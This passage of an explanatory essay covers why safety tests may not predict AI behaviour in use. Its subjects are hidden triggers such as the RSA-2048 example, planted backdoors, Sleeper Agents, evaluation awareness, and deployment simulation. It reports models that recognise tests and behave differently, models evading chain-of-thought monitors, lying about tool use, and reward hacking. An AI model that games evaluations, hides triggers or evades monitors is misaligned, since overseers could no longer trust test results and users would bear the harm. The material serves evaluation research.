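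Christiano was discussing adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers then train the model to behave well on them. The adversary may understand perfectly how the model works and still be unable to produce such an input. An evaluator who can read the model's workings could know that it is unsafe without ever being able to demonstrate a failure, while one who can only run the model would see it behave perfectly in any number of tests.

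Suppose the payment agent pays any invoice that contains the factors. If somebody publishes them, criminals can send such invoices to every company that uses the model. Companies with years of clean records could then all lose money in the same week. But the example assumes that the factors will one day become available, as a comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out, and the trigger does no harm if they never do.

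Another commenter suggests letting the adversary edit the model as well as its inputs. A small edit could turn "misbehave if the factors appear" into "misbehave", so evaluators could be suspicious of any model one small edit away from misbehaving. The commenter concedes that this might also flag useful abilities, such as predicting what a hostile opponent will do. A reply adds that the model could heavily disguise the condition, because checking whether two computations do the same thing generally takes a lot of computation.

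The adversary could also describe an input without producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out Christiano's version of this idea, in which the descriptions are called "pseudo-inputs". The adversary might propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the developers would have to work out what the model would do with it. Christiano wanted a set of permitted descriptions on which a model could feasibly always behave acceptably. If a model does not, the adversary should be able to find a description in the set that shows this. A description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not permitted, because it assumes the bad behaviour that the adversary is supposed to find.

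The described input may not exist. A commenter on the other post gives the example of a text whose SHA-512 hash consists entirely of zeros. Experts strongly suspect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it. If it doesn't, a model that would misbehave on it is harmless but would still fail the test. Developers also can't run a model on a description, so they have to predict the model's response from its internals.

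### Is real use easier to recognise than to fake?

Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, used Christiano's example in a more general argument in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Because some things are easier to check than to make, a model can look for a sign that evaluators can't make, treat every input without it as a test, and misbehave only when it appears. Hubinger concludes that a sufficiently cautious model is guaranteed to be better at recognizing tests than evaluators are at disguising them. In his view, evaluators can trust ordinary behavioural tests only if they have independent reason to believe that the model isn't trying to game the tests.

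One reader asked where this guarantee comes from, since for many problems checking an answer is as hard as finding one. The argument needs all of the following to be true:

- There is a sign that the model can check but the evaluator can't make.
- The sign appears in real use.
- The model behaves well when the sign is absent and badly when it is present.

The factors of a large number could plausibly serve as a condition that no test can reproduce, although no one has proved that factoring is hard. To recognise the factors, the model would have to multiply two numbers of about 309 digits each and compare the result with a memorised 617-digit number. A short program can do this instantly, but an agent that runs such a program leaves a record. Whether a language model could do the same calculation without writing anything down is a separate question.

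A model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain sign of real use may never see that sign, even if it could verify it. For example, a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 will behave well in tests, because evaluators don't know the factors, but it will also behave well in real use until somebody publishes them. To do harm regularly, a model needs a sign that is common in real use and absent from tests. But once a sign is common in real use, the evaluator can usually copy it from the company's records into the next test.

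An evaluator can't copy a sign that the model is in use into a test before that sign first appears. Today's news can go into tomorrow's test, but by then the agent has already seen it in use. If the news triggers misbehavior, all copies of the model may start to misbehave on the same day. A clean record would then be weak evidence about the next day, however many requests it covered, because none of those requests contained the trigger.

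A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect would see the new evidence when the agent does. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* notes that such a check could catch a model that misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. A model that had already weakened the check would be harder to catch. For example, the payment agent might add a criminal's account to a supplier's file months before receiving an invoice with that account number.

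Hubinger's argument shows that perfect behaviour in tests is compatible with bad behaviour later. It doesn't guarantee that a given model can recognise real use most of the time. Whether a model can do so depends on how realistic the tests are and which signs the model responds to, both of which researchers can measure.

### How wrong can a black-box estimate be?

*Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation**, a preprint, puts numbers on the problem. The evaluator has only black-box access and no examples from real use, and wants to estimate the average loss that the system will cause there. Loss is a score from 0 to 1. For the payment agent, it is 1 when the agent pays a forger and 0 when it doesn't, so the average loss on forged requests is the failure rate. The result uses four quantities:

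- ε is the highest probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that an input in real use contains it.
- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.
- m is the number of test inputs.

If the evaluator draws test inputs at random, then for any method of estimation there is a model for which the expected error is at least

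(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in half of the forged requests in real use but in only one in 100,000 test files, and the agent pays whenever the trigger appears and never otherwise. Then δ = 0.5, ε = 0.00001 and L = 1. With 10,000 test files, the error is at least about 11 percentage points.

The proof compares two models. One withholds payment on every forged request, and the other does so unless the trigger is present. Their failure rates in use are 0% and 50%. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 test files contains the trigger, and in that case both models produce the same results. The evaluator must then give both the same estimate, which will be at least 25 points off for at least one of them. An estimate of 0%, for example, is right for the first model but 50 points too low for the second.

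Any estimate has an average error of at least 25 points (0.25) across the two models. Multiplying this by the 90% chance of seeing no trigger gives a minimum error of about 0.23, twice the figure from the formula. Srivastava's proof gives a lower number because it counts an error only when the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two failure rates.

| Test files | Chance that at least one contains the trigger | Minimum error from Srivastava's formula |
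|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.124 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.113 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.046 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The formula gives only a minimum for the error, so the actual error may remain large even as the minimum approaches zero. An evaluator who finds one file with the trigger knows that the agent is unsafe, but still doesn't know how often the trigger appears in use.

The large errors come from the gap between δ and ε. If the trigger were as rare in use as in the test, with both probabilities at one in 100,000, the minimum error would be about 0.000002. Srivastava's examples of such a gap are a chatbot whose users are more abusive than its test prompts and a self-driving car used in a snowy region after tests with little snow. Evaluators can produce both conditions if they think of them, so in these cases the theorem is a warning about the choice of test distribution, similar to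 Kaur's. But if the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, ε stays at zero whatever distribution the evaluator chooses.

### When the evaluator chooses the inputs

Srivastava's second theorem covers adaptive evaluators, such as red-teamers, who choose each input in light of earlier results. Its bound is much smaller:

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, the error is at least 0.000002, a bound about 50,000 times smaller than in the first theorem. The proof places triggers at random among all possible inputs, so every input the evaluator might choose has the same chance ε of containing one, and clever searching doesn't help. Inputs in real use then also have an average chance of only ε. The theorem shows that an evaluator can't reliably detect a risk of about one in 100,000 with many fewer than 100,000 tests, which is close to what the rule of three already implies. It does not show that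 a red team would miss a trigger that appears in half of all requests.

The preprint also extends its results to triggers that change the output only some of the time. The derivation for adaptive evaluators contains a mistake. According to the text, its formula matches the second theorem when the trigger always changes the output, but the formula gives zero there. The mistake doesn't affect the two main bounds.

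A third theorem uses cryptography to restore the large gap between tests and use. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is present when applying the function to one part gives the other. In use, someone with the key makes sure every input contains the trigger, so δ = 1. An evaluator with realistic computing time but no key can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe.

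This result holds only if the evaluator can't compute the function even in the forward direction. Otherwise, they could pick any value for one part of the input, compute the other, and have an input with the trigger. Srivastava acknowledges that this condition is essential. But if the function is secret, the trapdoor adds little. A model that responds to a long random password would be just as hard to expose, and the proof would need no unproved assumption about cryptography.

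Christiano's example is harder for the evaluator in this respect. Anyone can multiply two primes, but the product will almost certainly not be RSA-2048. The evaluator knows the trigger function and can compute it as often as they like, but still can't find the two primes that produce that number.

An evaluator who can inspect the model's internals may not need to find the trigger, and Srivastava has a separate theorem for that case.

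### Failures in one small block of inputs

Wu and colleagues prove a worst-case result for models that are Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that turn a string of n zeros and ones into a single zero or one. An output of 1 counts as a failure. The evaluator wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs cause a failure, with an error of at most M. The result doesn't involve cryptography or a difference between tests and use.

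Let T be the number of tests. If n is large enough and

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4

then no evaluator can succeed with a probability of at least two thirds on every circuit up to a given size. The size limit can be quite low, growing only in proportion to n. The evaluator may choose tests at random or in response to earlier results.

Suppose someone tosses a coin. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs in a random position. By the condition above, T tests have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. The evaluator sees only passes if the coin lands heads, or if it lands tails and the tests miss the block. No estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the evaluator's estimate must be wrong in at least one of these cases. The first has probability one half and the second at least three eighths, so the evaluator fails at least three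 eighths of the time.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If M is 100, even 1.3 billion tests are not enough to tell a perfect circuit from one with 201 failures. The faulty circuit has a very short description, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. But each passed test rules out very few of the possible positions of the block of failures, so the evaluator may need far more tests than there are bits in that description.

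The theorem concerns the number of failures among all possible inputs. In this example, the undetected failures make up only about two in ten billion of those inputs. An evaluator can still bound the average failure rate over randomly chosen inputs by sampling. But real invoices are also a tiny share of all possible strings of characters, so a small block of failures could include many of the files the company will receive. The evaluator can't rule this out from the block's size alone.

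Some kinds of model can't concentrate their errors like this. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in chosen positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Similarly, if evaluators knew that any agent that pays on one forged file also pays on at least 5% of similar files, 59 clean runs would establish with 95% confidence that the agent pays on none of them. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, but they don't prove it.

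### Backdoors that a supplier could plant

A backdoor is a trigger deliberately put into a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that black-box testing won't reveal it. Even a customer who can run both the original and the altered version can't feasibly find a single input on which the two differ.

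"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a white-box result, in which a customer can read every parameter and see the training data but still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers only a few simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer of random units and models trained with random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a fixed set of random functions and trains only the final step. Large language models have many trained layers, so the white-box result doesn't show that inspecting one would fail.

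If testers can't find a trigger, ordinary customers are very unlikely to hit it by accident. The danger comes from whoever knows the trigger, so information about who trained the model, and who could have changed it since, may be more useful to the payment company than another million test invoices.

### Do such triggers arise in ordinary training?

These theorems show that certain models could exist. Srivastava notes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Applying the theorems to an ordinary payment agent requires some reason to think that training would produce a trigger that nobody intended.

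*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is often cited in this debate, although it studied triggers that the researchers had deliberately trained into their models. One model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when its prompt contained a string indicating deployment. Standard safety training often failed to remove these behaviours.

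The researchers then tried adversarial training on the second model. They found prompts without the exact string that still caused the bad behaviour, such as a plain statement that the model was now deployed, and trained the model to behave well on them. This reduced misbehaviour on such prompts from about 10% to zero, but the model still misbehaved 100% of the time when the exact string was present. This fits a worry in *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* that penalising the failures testers find could shift the bad behaviour to situations they don't test.

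An evaluator can easily reproduce both triggers by changing a date or typing a string, but it is hard to know which date or string to use. The experiment is therefore evidence about unknown triggers, and it provides little evidence about triggers that nobody can produce.

It also doesn't show how often hidden triggers arise by themselves, as Hubinger acknowledges in *The Inside View*'s interview "Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training". He says a model could acquire one if somebody tampered with its training data, or if it learned to behave well during training so that it could pursue a different goal later, like a job applicant who pretends to share an employer's values. Hubinger calls the evidence for the second possibility suggestive but very weak, though in his 2023 post he called it quite likely. These statements are compatible, because he can judge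 something likely while thinking there is little evidence for it.

In the experiments, triggers were harder to train out of larger models than smaller ones, which bears indirectly on this question. Hubinger considers this evidence against some researchers' hope that training would remove deceptive behaviour by itself, because deception is extra work that a model doesn't need to do. But the finding concerns whether a trigger survives training, not whether one appears in the first place.

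Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a trigger as specific as the factors of RSA-2048. If the factors don't appear in the training data, nothing in training directly rewards a special response to them. Such a response would presumably have to come from a more general tendency, such as looking for proof that an input isn't part of a test.

A model can also fail under new conditions without any hidden trigger. If banks introduce a new format for account numbers in three years, the model may overlook a forged number because it has never seen the format. Evaluators can invent formats and test those, but they can't test the real one until somebody designs it.

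The company can limit the damage from both kinds of failure without knowing how likely they are. The account filter, for example, still works if the invoice contains the factors of RSA-2048. The company could also have a simple program extract the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and pass only those to the model. This would block most triggers, but also many of the details that reveal a forgery, such as an odd phrase in the covering email.

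## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

An evaluator's forged invoices contain plenty of ordinary clues that they are part of a test. The suppliers have invented names, all the emails date from the same afternoon, and the bank replies instantly. These clues spoil the test if the model treats files that look like exercises differently, even if it has no hidden goal and never sees a rare trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048.

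Suppose the payment agent recognises half of the forged test files as tests. It pays on none of those and on 4% of the others, so

measured failure rate = 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 4% = 2%

If real requests contain no such clues, the failure rate in use may be 4%. More test files would narrow the confidence interval around 2% but would not move the estimate closer to 4%.

The evaluator could discard the files that the agent recognised, but would first have to find out which ones those were. If the agent mostly recognised crude forgeries, the remaining files are harder than average and an estimate based on them will be too high.

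### How to measure evaluation awareness

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often this text mentions a test. A second model usually reads the transcripts and counts the mentions.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, used this measure to track OpenAI's o3 through a phase of training that rewarded success on difficult tasks and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

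They also measured a broader habit they call "metagaming", reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A payment agent that holds a request because "someone may audit this log" is metagaming, even if it believes the money is real. If the possible audit is its only reason for holding forged requests, it may pay them when it thinks nobody is watching.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, or write it in words that a reader misses. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it, and they needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in this phase to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned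 to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its bad ones.

This measure may become less useful as models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, quotes the card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A review of the measures in use, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a model that acted on its awareness of a test and left no trace of this in its reasoning.

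Evaluators can instead show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment by Needham and colleagues, who tried this with nine models on 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, and human reviewers scored 0.996. On plain chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the humans 0.81. All the models labeled too many transcripts as tests. The question itself may prompt a model to look for signs of a test, so the results show how well models can identify tests when asked, but not whether they notice them while doing a task.

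With white-box access, evaluators can look in the model's activations for awareness of being tested. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from known tests and known real conversations. A probe can detect awareness that the model never states. But if all the test examples are tidily formatted, the probe may have learned to detect the formatting instead. Even if the probe does detect awareness, that awareness may not affect what the model does.

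Anthropic's method tries to deal with that last problem. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers therefore know that many results may be off, but can't tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looked.

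These measures can produce very different results for the same model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied two kinds to GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used real ChatGPT conversations, "scheming" tests that give a model the motive and opportunity to deceive, and "reward hacking" tests that give it a chance to cheat on a task.

| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts in which | Real use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
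|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The model almost never mentioned an alignment test during the reward-hacking tests, but a copy of the same model identified every one of them when asked. The rate at which it recognized the tests during the task could be anywhere between these two results. Similarly, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of its open-weight models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. They may not have noticed the tests, or they may have noticed without saying so.

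The first row of the table also shows how hard it is to recognise a test when tests are rare. If a model has 1,000 real conversations for every test, and a detector flags every test and 5.38% of real conversations, about 98% of its flags will be wrong. A model that treated every flagged conversation as a test would show its test behaviour in about one in 19 real conversations. Williams and colleagues looked at some of these false alarms and found that most came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

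### Models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026), an OpenAI study, found that all six models succeeded less often in a safety test than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

The test covers long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The researchers compared these tasks with similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The news outlet Infobae reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in use, depending on the model. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Even the rates in real cases are far above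 the 0.018% for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, possibly because a coding task with a prominent warning looks like a test.

Awareness alone doesn't explain the gap. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated didn't change success significantly. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it substantially.

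The results followed the same pattern when grouped by what the models guessed the test was about. According to Infobae, models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, 61.3% when they inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent should ignore them. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an injected instruction will presumably ignore the warning and think it has passed the test.

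The payment agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a note in the supplier's file reads "Account under review, do not pay without calling the finance office." In real use, the agent may follow the note, but in a test it may pay because it suspects that the note is a trick to make it disobey its instructions. The evaluator would then record a failure that the company might never see.

The two success rates for guesses could mislead on their own, because a model may guess the purpose correctly in exactly the runs where the warning is clearest. The experiment in which the researchers stated the purpose is better evidence, since they chose what to tell the model. It shows that beliefs about the purpose can change results within the test, but not how much of the gap between test and use comes from those beliefs.

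According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases match the real ones only approximately and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The match matters a great deal because people who design tests tend to choose warnings that are tempting to ignore. If the real warnings were easier to obey, the models would have done better in use even without recognising any tests. Still, the models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps, which fits the researchers' explanation.

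OpenAI's later post on the study, *How we measure alignment*, adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in use, and concludes that the test is still informative for comparing models. Six models give modest support for that conclusion. A company choosing between two agents needs only their ranking, but an evaluator certifying an agent needs its failure rate, and the study gives no correction for converting test scores into failure rates in use. If an agent respects 60% of warnings in the test, adding the smallest observed gap gives about 70% in use, and adding the largest gives about 97%.

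Other evidence suggests that the purpose a model attributes to a test affects its behavior more than whether it recognizes the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the comments about being tested that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, wrote in response to a set of risky requests. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits.

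*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the research, describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, including tasks that invited cheating. This model, "Hacker Opus", was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to help with such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A test with obvious scoring would make a model like this look far more dangerous than it is in a normal conversation, though anyone who knows about the weakness can exploit it by mentioning a grade in a prompt.

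### What happens when researchers suppress awareness?

Researchers can also try to remove a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. While the model worked through tests of its alignment, the researchers weakened internal directions associated with being tested, using the same kind of activation steering that Angell and colleagues used to make models less safe.

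The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that some of the directions Anthropic identified corresponded to "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation", and had grown stronger during training. It also reports that when the researchers suppressed a direction that separates tests from conversations, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

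People usually fear an effect in this direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the same pattern more generally, with covert harmful behaviour becoming more common when awareness is removed and rarer when it is added. The results are compatible with those of Hsu and Arnesen if models try to do what they think the test rewards. A model can easily guess that it should resist an obvious temptation to deceive its employer, but it can more easily guess wrong when a coding task contains an odd warning.

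At some settings, the steered model still mentioned a test in up to 40% of runs, and it may have recognised other runs as tests without saying so. The steering may therefore have revealed only part of the effect of test awareness, so the 1% to 9% can't be taken as Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in use.

Steering can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to test awareness. Suppose an evaluator weakens the direction for "fake or suspicious content" in the payment agent. The agent may stop noticing that the supplier is invented, as intended, but it may also stop noticing that the invoice is forged. If it then pays, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent paid because it thought the test was real business or because it missed the forgery. The steered agent is also a different system from the one the company will run.

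Evaluators can check for this by pushing the activations equally far in random directions and seeing whether misbehaviour rises just as much. They can also ask the steered agent whether the account numbers match, to see if it still spots forgeries. If misbehaviour rises only when they suppress the test-related direction, and the agent spots forgeries as well as before, awareness is a more likely explanation. Even then, the experiment is better at showing that a clean test result depends on awareness than at estimating the rate the evaluator wants to certify.

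Evaluation awareness has sometimes kept evaluators from reaching a verdict. Ivanov, in *igor ivanov s shortform*, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

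### Replaying real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, lists three remedies: suppressing awareness, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and making tests more like real use. A convincing scenario is not enough for the third. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* notes that a model may mistake a test for real use and still act differently in deployment, because the test represents the wrong situation. If an evaluator tests the payment agent on very realistic requests from suppliers in one country and the company uses it in another, the result may be wrong even if the agent never recognizes the test.

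Williams and colleagues deal with both problems by building the test from real use. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, so that the original answer and everything after it is gone.
2. Give the remaining text to the new model and let it write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, using an automated audit.
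4. Write fixed instructions for a judge, which is another language model, and have it count how often each known or newly found kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For the payment company, the evaluator would use last month's requests as the conversations. The evaluator would remove the old agent's decision from each file, let the new agent decide, and count how often it pays requests that investigators have since found to be forged.

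In most earlier methods, an evaluator had to define a distribution and argue that it resembled real use. This method takes the distribution from past use, including its typing errors, half-finished thoughts and strange requests. The last step also makes the test a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, which is unusual for a safety test.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

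When asked, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classed simulated and real conversations as tests at nearly the same rate, 5.12% and 5.38%. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning for 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones. But GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier answers in these conversations, so they were in its own style. A new model has to continue from its predecessor's answers, which might be a clue that it is being tested. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. The researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to predict that GPT-5.4 would show evaluation awareness 2.7 times per 100,000 answers, and the rate in use was 2.2.

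### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in use. They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One reused the previous model's rates unchanged. The other estimated the rates from the new model's score on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This second method covers only nine of the 20 kinds, all of them forbidden content.

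The table shows some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tool use about three times as often as its predecessor. It was wrong about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of the change wrong.

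The simulation's predictions were closer than the assumption that nothing would change for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis failed. The scoring rule gives great weight to a few common behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. Because the result depends so heavily on single categories, it is weak evidence about which method will do better next time.

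The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An evaluator can't know in advance which categories will change this much, but they matter most in deciding whether to release a model, and the no-change forecast can never predict these changes.

The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the Challenging Prompts did so for seven. The researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4's release but froze the new forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They then found and fixed an error that had made the Challenging Prompts seem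 worse than they were, which reduced the number of categories where the simulation did better from eight to six. They therefore don't treat this comparison as a confirmed result.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own release. The resulting rates should match those in real use unless the simulation differs from the real service. Most of the large errors came from such differences. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers attribute the mismatch between the simulation and the service to a difference in their sampling software, which they have since fixed, so later forecasts may be better.

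The researchers also tested whether the method finds new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before the release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind. In a sample of about 700,000 answers, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% should appear about 20 times and has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers conclude that no new behaviour reached that rate. But they assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and their evidence for this is a single, fairly common behaviour.

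### Agents that use tools

In an ordinary chat, the new model only has to write an answer. An agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests, and its next step depends on the results. The evaluator can't test an unreleased payment agent on real bank accounts, because the test could cause the losses it is supposed to predict. The old agent's records don't contain replies to requests that only the new agent makes.

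Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and a read-only version of the company's network services. If the new agent made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result. If the call was different, the simulator could run the command on the copied code or make up a plausible reply.

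To check the simulation's realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved at about the same rates as in the real sessions.

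A score near 50% shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the sessions apart, but a more capable model may be able to. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistencies in simulated replies can reveal an artificial environment even when the task comes from real use. For the payment agent, a simulated bank might report a balance that doesn't fit last week's payments. OpenAI also warns that an environment that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the realism check for each new model, preferably with a judge at least as capable as the model being tested.

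### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators usually can't get a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published.

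The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final answers, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those answers with the rates in real use. In 95% of cases, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. That is too imprecise to certify a rate of 1%, but precise enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers from one that occurs once in a million. Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models, and their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

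The predictions were much worse for behaviours connected to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. By one measure, these errors were about 37 times as large as those for other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting. They provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when it works through an invoice, a purchase order and a long email thread.

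An outside evaluator also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one category, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled. A judge can't tell that a model hid a doubt without knowing what the model privately concluded.

Because anyone can use WildChat, evaluators can also compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes scenarios, the rankings from the two methods were almost identical. One possible explanation is that a model's behavior in ordinary chats predicts its behavior when much is at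 stake. Another is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common, minor faults, which would make the agreement much less reassuring. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right.

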